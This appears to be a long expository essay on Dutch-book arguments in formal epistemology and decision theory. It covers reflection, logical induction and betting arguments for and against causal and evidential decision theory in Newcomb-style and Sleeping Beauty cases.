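The cider example also violates the rule that a current belief should equal the average of the expected later beliefs. Jack's belief in "cider, and I finish" is 0.45 before the choice. Afterwards it will be 0.7 or 0, with equal probability, so the average is 0.35 and the sure loss is the difference of 0.10.

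The requirement follows from van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says that, given that an agent's later degree of belief in A will be r, its current degree of belief in A should also be r. William Talbott's counterexample concerns forgetting. Someone who eats spaghetti one night in ten, and had it last night, is 99% sure today that they had it but expects to be 10% sure in a year. A bookie can sell this person a bet that they had spaghetti for 99 cents now and buy it back for 10 cents in a year, but expecting to forget last night's dinner is no reason to be less sure of it now. In Christensen's counterexample, someone has taken a drug that will soon make them believe they can fly.

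Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts the progress of its own thinking but not whatever beliefs a psychedelic pill might produce. That is sensible, but the agent needs something other than the betting argument to decide which future beliefs to trust, because the bookie profits in the same way from the pill as from a badly made plan. Other philosophers have looked for a difference between the two kinds of loss. Briggs holds that violating conditionalization reveals inconsistency, whereas violating reflection may reveal only self-doubt. Simon Huttegger accepts reflection as an ideal of consistency, but allows that in bad circumstances it can be most rational to fall short of it.

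In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) trace the disagreement partly to how each side imagines the betting. Their agent now believes to degree 0.5 that a fair coin lands heads. It will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads but stay at 0.5 if it lands tails, so it expects its later belief to be 0.75. Today, a bookie pays the agent 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads. If the agent's price is still 50 cents tomorrow, the bookie sells it two such bets. The agent loses 50 cents either way.

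An agent could improve on this by looking at its own price, since it would post 50 cents only after tails. An agent that starts out unsure of its own beliefs can learn from the price in this way, and then it no longer violates reflection. If the bookie must instead fix every offer in advance and can't react to the agent's behaviour, this agent is safe even while it still violates reflection. But an agent that knows its own beliefs and gives up an earlier certainty for no reason loses under every set-up that Zollman and Dorst consider. They leave open which set-up is the right test.

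A bookie can enforce less if it can bet on X but not on the agent's future beliefs. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, show that an agent is then safe from sure losses if and only if each of its beliefs is some weighted average of the beliefs it might hold next. The weights need not be accurate. An agent that treats two news reports as independent, when one copied the other, will overreact to the second, but the bookie cannot guarantee that the agent loses. Catonini and Lanzani also define a weaker kind of Dutch book, in which the agent loses on average whichever hypothesis is true, and this agent is vulnerable to it. But the bookie must know better than the agent how the reports came about, so the loss is evidence of a mistake about the world more than of a conflict among the agent's beliefs.

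*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap as D, the largest difference between the probabilities that a model's current prediction and its expected future prediction give to any event. If the model cannot lose more than it has, a bookie can take at most D / (1 + D) of its starting wealth for certain, or one eleventh for the gap of 0.10 in the cider example. Many machine-learning models only approximate conditionalization. For every such model in the study, formulas that would agree on which data to collect next if the model met the requirement often chose different data. How much harm this did depended mainly on the accuracy of the model's predictions, which a Dutch book does not measure.

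### Beliefs that change by thinking

An agent can also change its beliefs by working something out, and conditionalization doesn't help with this. An agent that fully obeys the laws of probability and is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must already be certain of every theorem that follows from them, proved or unproved.

In the comments on Jack's essay, a user called taw pressed this point with the Collatz conjecture, which was then unproved. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Taw argued that the conjecture is true in every universe or false in every universe, so the only possible probabilities are 0 and 1. By this argument, anyone who answers 0.5 is already Dutch-booked, because if the conjecture is true they will sell a guaranteed dollar for 50 cents. Another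 commenter asked whether taw was certain either that 182,547,553 is prime or that it is not, and would agree to pay 10 dollars if wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that probabilities describe states of knowledge, and that an agent is open to a Dutch book only if someone who knows nothing the agent doesn't could construct a bet that the agent would knowably lose. This extends the ban on better-informed bookies from facts about the world to facts about mathematics, and it seems the right way to defend a belief of 0.5. But it does not explain how such beliefs should fit together. If taw first asks for the probability of X, and then for that of "X, and this proof of X is correct", a person who checks the proof may give the second a higher number. According to a further reply, this is acceptable as long as the agent never holds both numbers at once and raises its belief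 in X as soon as it sees the proof. The same reply described the general problem, logical uncertainty, as unsolved.

How much a bookie can calculate also matters. Besides the result by Paris, the essay's thread contains a short proof sketch that detecting a Dutch book is NP-hard. Suppose an agent will sell a 1-dollar ticket on each of n statements of the form "p and not-q and r", and each ticket pays n + 1 dollars if its statement is true. A bookie who buys all the tickets spends n dollars, and gets back at least n + 1 if any statement is true and nothing otherwise. So the bookie is sure to profit exactly when at least one of the statements must be true, regardless of whether p, q, r and the other variables are true. A fast test for this would also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Zollman and Dorst argue that a bookie who can solve such problems proves little against an agent who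 cannot, and that the two should share the same limits.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from MIRI, turned this idea into a formal criterion. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices for unit bets on mathematical statements. A slow process proves theorems one after another, while traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. Each trader's strategy must be computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

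The logical induction criterion is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book, because a trader may make some money as long as its profits stay bounded. It is also stronger in one respect, because a trader can exploit the reasoner without a profit that is guaranteed in advance. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n, where each share pays $1 if the claim is true. If about one digit in ten is a 7 and no efficient method predicts which, a trader who keeps selling the reasoner these shares earns an average of about 20 cents on each. To prevent this, the price must approach 10 cents long before anyone has calculated the digits.

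The same kind of trader forces beliefs to settle, which conditionalization alone does not ensure. In Demski's example, an agent considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the coin is fair, the agent's belief in either hypothesis will swing between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and a trader can buy low and sell high on every swing. A Bayesian can reply that the agent was certain the coin was not fair. Demski answers that the real world is always too big to be among an agent's hypotheses, so good behaviour should not depend on the agent having the true hypothesis.

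Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets their criterion and proved that every logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs, though not quite as van Fraassen's principle requires. If X is the statement "tomorrow's belief in X will be below 0.5", then X is true whenever tomorrow's belief is 0.4, so today's belief in X, given that tomorrow's will be 0.4, should be 1, not 0.4. The paper therefore uses a slightly weaker condition.

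None of this guarantees a good answer by any particular time. The proofs apply in the limit or after a time that has only poor known bounds, and the algorithm is too inefficient to be practical. The algorithm also does not decide what to think about or how to act. Demski adds that two logical inductors need not come to trust each other about statements that can be neither proved nor refuted, however long they run.

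One LessWrong commenter doubted that the bookies contribute anything, arguing that we must work out what a limited reasoner can know before we can choose traders with matching limits. Much does depend on the choice to limit traders to polynomial time. But Garrabrant and colleagues derived convergence, calibration and self-trust from the limit on traders' profits, instead of assuming each separately.

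## Betting arguments against causal decision theory

The Dutch books described so far exploit an agent's beliefs or its preferences among outcomes. A Dutch book can also exploit the rule an agent uses to turn beliefs and values into choices. Demski and others have mostly directed such arguments at causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent judges an act only by its effects. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent also considers what the act is evidence of.

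### Two values for one act

CDT and EDT can disagree when someone has predicted your choice. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the transparent one adds $1,000 either way. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always find the million.

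In another standard case, Death in Damascus, Death's appointment book names the city where you will die tomorrow, and the book is never wrong. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you die if you are in the city named in the book. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, works through the case with survival worth 100 and death worth 0. Your choice cannot change the book, so CDT uses your present beliefs about what is in it:

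value of staying = 100 × P(the book names Aleppo).

If you think the book is equally likely to name either city, staying and fleeing are each worth 50 under CDT. EDT instead uses the probability that the book names Aleppo given that you stay, which is 0. Both acts are then worth 0.

CDT's advice here is also unstable. As you lean towards staying, you gain evidence that the book names Damascus, and fleeing starts to look better. Solomon favours a version of CDT in which you keep taking such evidence into account until your beliefs stop changing, which in this case happens at 0.5 for each city.

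### A side bet on survival

In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Demski turned the gap between these two values into a sure loss. While choosing a city, the agent may also buy a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. Because the bet is part of the choice, a CDT agent values it the same way as the rest, at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, and buys it. Once the agent has acted, but before it learns anything else, the bookie offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now knows which city it chose and is sure that Death will be there, so it accepts.

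| Outcome | Side bet | Second deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent dies | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent survives | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The agent can foresee the second deal, but refusing the side bet would not prevent it, because the bookie will offer the deal either way. Buying the side bet therefore still looks like a gain of 0.5.

The argument has three main premises:

- The agent prices a bet by causal expectations while choosing and by evidential ones afterwards.
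- It gives the act in question a probability above 0.
- It cannot bind its later self to refuse the second deal.

One possible objection to the first premise is that CDT is a rule for choosing acts, not for forming beliefs, so the agent never really expects to survive. Demski answers that a bet placed as part of a choice is part of an act, so the same rule must apply to it.

A user called Diffractor doubted that the trick would work beyond Death in Damascus. Suppose an agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray disturbed its workings, in which case it would lose a further 1,000. CDT values the right path at about −10, but EDT values it at −1,010, because going right is evidence of a ray. To exploit this gap, a bookie might charge 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But going right with the bet is worth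 −10 − 1 + 12 = +1, which makes it the best option, so going right is no longer evidence of a ray and CDT and EDT no longer disagree about its value.

Demski replied that the stakes can be too small to affect the choice. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before the choice, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 units if it goes right and a ray hits. During the choice, it sells the bet back for a tenth of that price, losing the other nine tenths. Selling makes sense if the agent intends to go left, because the bet pays only if it goes right. But the loss is certain only if the sale still stands when a ray overrides that intention. Otherwise, the agent still holds the bet in the one case where it pays.

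### The revised argument

Demski had called his argument a rough sketch, and in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* he asked readers what assumptions a general theorem would need. In October 2020 he gave his own answer. The new argument applies to any act with a probability above 0 for which the causal and evidential values differ. It also reverses the timing, so the agent buys before the choice and sells during it. If the causal value of the act is the higher one, the steps are as follows:

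1. Just before the choice, the bookie offers a contract on the act. If the agent does the act, the contract pays its causal value minus whatever the agent actually gets from it. Otherwise it pays nothing.
2. The agent is not yet choosing, so it uses its ordinary conditional beliefs. To this agent the contract is worth the probability of the act times the gap between the two values. It will therefore pay some small price, 2d.
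3. During the choice, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for d. Each act now comes in two versions, with and without the sale.
4. When the agent considers doing the act, it expects the contract to pay the causal value minus the causal value, which is zero. When it considers any other act, the contract cannot pay. It therefore prefers to sell in every case.

The agent has paid 2d and received d, so it has lost d. In Death in Damascus, for example, a contract on staying pays the agent 50 if it stays and dies, but costs it 50 if it stays and survives. Beforehand, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will stay and is sure that it will die if it does, so it values the contract at 25. It might pay 20 for the contract and sell it back for 10, losing 10.

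The bookie needs to know only the two values of the act and its probability, all of which the agent also knows, so the bookie is not cheating. The agent learns nothing new between the two offers, so it has not sensibly changed its mind either.

A defender of CDT can still reply that an agent able to calculate the best act will know what it is going to do, so that act has probability 1 and the argument doesn't apply to the others. In Newcomb's problem, if a CDT agent is certain that it will take both boxes, CDT and EDT give the same expected payoff for doing so. They differ only on taking one box, which has probability 0. Demski accepted this, but noted that the defender must then give up CDT's usual treatment of Death in Damascus. He also thought that realistic agents are rarely certain of their own acts.

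Demski had often justified the uncertainty by random exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries each option to learn about it. By 2020 he was less keen on this and suggested instead that an agent should not give probability 0 to anything it has not logically ruled out. A commenter argued that exploration undermines the argument. Suppose the agent decides to flee and sell the contract, but exploration makes it stay. If the sale was part of the act it failed to carry out, the agent still holds the contract just when the contract matters. Demski answered that CDT is a theory of what agents ought to do, including agents that explore, and that under CDT they ought to make the losing trades. He added that an agent with limited computing power may be unsure which act it will calculate to be best. The second answer seems stronger, because it doesn't require the agent to act against its own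 choice.

Another commenter pointed out that buying the contract might change what the agent later does. Demski's argument assumes that it doesn't, and he suggested multiplying the payoffs by 0.001 to make this plausible. Ordinary Dutch-book arguments similarly assume that betting on an event doesn't make it more likely. Demski conceded that this reply was not fully convincing, and that different laws of probability might apply to acts under our control, though he did not know what they would be.

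### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a simpler way to take money from CDT agents. In their first scenario, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds money with probability 0.25, so the buyer's expected result is

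0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT recommends buying nothing. CDT uses the buyer's beliefs about what is already in the boxes. At least one box must hold money, so the buyer's probabilities that each box holds money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Buying that box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends the purchase. After paying, even a CDT buyer will value the box at only 75 cents.

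The buyer loses money on average in this scenario, but in a second scenario he is certain to lose. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The CDT buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing Monday's offer and buying nothing on Tuesday.

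The seller seems to know more than the buyer, which an ordinary Dutch book does not allow. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller never looks inside. They call Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT".

### Defences of causal decision theory

The seller needs to predict a CDT agent only slightly better than chance, which answers the defence that nobody could predict one well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she makes money on average with any prize between $2 and about $2.22. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that people are fairly predictable at rock-paper-scissors, and that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

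A buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin would be harder to predict and could make money, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin. A seller who can see the toss could also empty both boxes in response, which would give a CDT buyer a reason not to toss.

Other defences depend on which version of CDT the agent follows. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, proposed another Dutch book, called Psycho Insurance. An agent can press a button, which costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and wins $1 if she did not. The agent can then bet that the predictor was right, which wins 50 cents if she was and loses $1.50 if she wasn't. An agent that presses and bets loses 50 cents either way. According to Ahmed, CDT recommends doing both to anyone who thinks it more likely than not that the predictor foresaw a press.

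In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that an agent should not still hold such a belief after deliberating. He finds three states in which the agent's beliefs and choice could settle. The agent can be confident of pressing, which is worth −50 cents, confident of not pressing, which is worth +50 cents, or evenly undecided, which is worth nothing. Under a version of CDT that selects the best of these, the agent never presses and avoids the loss. A version that permits any of them may still allow the agent to press, though Schwarz doubts that being confident of pressing is stable. An agent that was sure the predictor had foreseen a press, and then did not press, might conclude that the predictor was wrong. It would then refuse the bet and end up with nothing, which is better than losing 50 cents.

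This is a good reply to Ahmed, but it does not help a buyer in Adversarial Offer, where no definite choice is stable. A buyer who expects to take the first box would rather take the second, and one who expects to buy nothing would rather buy either. A buyer who thinks they are equally likely to take either box still assigns each a causal value of 50 cents, net of its price, while a seller who predicts correctly three times in four makes a profit.

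Solomon's defence relies on risk aversion. In a similar case, the Frustrater, an agent can take an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes. If a predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, she put $100 in the other. If she expected it to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. An agent following ordinary CDT never takes the envelope, because at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more. Solomon considers a risk-averse version of CDT that starts from the worst outcome of each act and gives less than the usual weight to the chance of doing better. Suppose the agent weights improvements by the square of their probability, and thinks the predictor expected the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25. It then values each box at $31.25, less than the $40 in the envelope, so it takes the envelope.

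Under the same rule, a buyer who thinks a box in Adversarial Offer is equally likely to be full or empty would value it at −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −$0.25 and refuse to buy it. But a seller who is right 90% of the time could raise the prize to $5. The buyer would then value the box at −1 + 0.25 × 5 = $0.25, buy it, and lose $0.50 on average. Risk aversion makes this agent harder to exploit, but a more accurate predictor can still do so. Solomon adds that defenders of CDT could call risk aversion irrational, but they would then have to explain away the intuition that one should take the envelope.

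Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a more thorough change, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and rates each option by the set that is worst for it. In one set the first box is probably empty, and in another the second box is probably empty, so the buyer refuses both. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that it no longer has the single degree of belief in each statement that the original Dutch-book argument assumed.

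Finally, a defender of CDT can accept the loss. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a game in which two people each decide whether to open a box. In one state of the world, a player who opens the box wins $60. In the other, each player who opens it costs both players $40. A CDT agent paired with its clone opens the box and, with a side bet bought beforehand, loses $5 in either state. The author still thinks CDT is right here, because neither player's choice affects the other's. This position is consistent, but it is harder to hold about the 20-cent fee, which a single agent pays to avoid its own later choice.

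### Whether evidential decision theory does better

EDT avoids the losses in Adversarial Offer, but Demski acknowledged in 2019 that both theories are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that an agent can want its later self to make a different choice from the one it will make. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Before looking, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. Without the commitment, it would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

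Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is less serious than CDT's inconsistency. The EDT agent changes its mind because it has seen what is in the boxes, while the CDT buyer learns nothing comparable between Monday and Tuesday. In 2020, Demski made the related point that an EDT agent has no reason to want its later self to choose differently if payoffs depend only on the acts it actually takes, and not on what it would have done in other circumstances. That condition holds in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but not in the version with transparent boxes.

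EDT can also earn less than CDT. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and calls "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the player's strategy hears the call and guesses the result of the toss. An EDT player calls "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and earns 42 on average. Under a version of CDT due to Dmitri Gallow, the player always calls "Up", which doesn't reveal the result. The player then receives 40, 400, 40 or 28 with equal probability, an average of 127. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot appeal to its higher average earnings in Newcomb's problem. This weakens arguments from average earnings, but unlike the CDT buyer, the EDT player never pays to avoid its own later choice.

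Betting arguments give a less one-sided result in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. "Halfers" think her degree of belief in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

Christopher Hitchcock and Briggs each devised a pair of bets, one offered on Sunday and the other at every waking. The bookie adds a tiny bonus to each bet, left out here, so that Beauty strictly prefers to accept.

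| Bets | Heads, one waking | Tails, two wakings |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's | −15 + 10 = −5 | +15 − 20 = −5 |
| Briggs's | +15 − 20 = −5 | −15 + 10 = −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT accepts Hitchcock's waking bet because she counts only this one bet, which wins or loses 10 with equal probability. A halfer who follows EDT refuses it because, if she accepts now, she should expect to accept at any other waking too. She would then lose 20 on tails, so she values the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. Briggs's waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 at each waking on tails. A thirder who follows EDT counts both wins and values it at −20/3 + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she accepts for the bonus. A thirder who follows CDT values it at about −3.33 and refuses. Briggs proved that, under certain assumptions, CDT thirders and EDT halfers are safe from such Dutch books.

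Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, disputes half of this result with a Dutch book against CDT thirders in a generalized version of the problem. Together with Hitchcock's bets, it would leave CDT with no safe answer. Korzukhin argues that the problem arises because CDT lets the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible affect the agent's decision. But EDT may have no safe answer either. In 2015 Conitzer published a Dutch book against EDT agents in another variant. It works against both halfers and thirders if Beauty treats her choice as evidence about what she would do in a different but symmetrical situation. The halfer position itself remains in dispute. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that if Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads while dreaming, learning that someone has woken her today should lower that credence.

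Jack worried about Dutch books against new decision theories, and the Sleeping Beauty results extend that worry to the two established ones. The results also support the main thesis of *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, because whether a belief of 1/2 makes Beauty vulnerable to a given set of bets depends on how she makes decisions.

### Why the two values should agree

In 2019 Demski concluded that causal and evidential expectations should be equal. He used "CDT" to mean any method of working out what would happen if an agent took a given action, including methods not based on physical causes. He argued that such a method must also account for logical connections, such as the one between an agent's choice and a prediction made by running a copy of its program.

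By 2020 Demski no longer took this as a reason to prefer EDT. An agent can keep using CDT as long as its causal expectations match its evidential ones. CDT is also more general, since evidential expectations are undefined for an act with probability 0. He also thought that CDT did better in Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which an agent reasoning about its own proofs wrongly concludes that crossing a bridge would be disastrous.

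The betting argument enforces this agreement only weakly for unlikely acts. If the agent in Death in Damascus thought itself only 1% likely to stay, the contract on staying would be worth 0.5 instead of 25. Any sure loss counts in a traditional Dutch-book argument, but a standard like logical induction, which tolerates bounded losses, might allow large disagreements about rare acts to last a long time. If an act has probability 0, Demski could show only that CDT would rate doing the act and paying to cancel the contract above doing the act alone. This is not a Dutch book, because the agent may do neither.

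Agreement between the two values also does not settle what to do in Newcomb's problem. Demski argued that an EDT agent should treat its act as evidence about the prediction only if the predictor knows something about the act that the agent does not. If the predictor knows no more than the agent, EDT also recommends taking both boxes.
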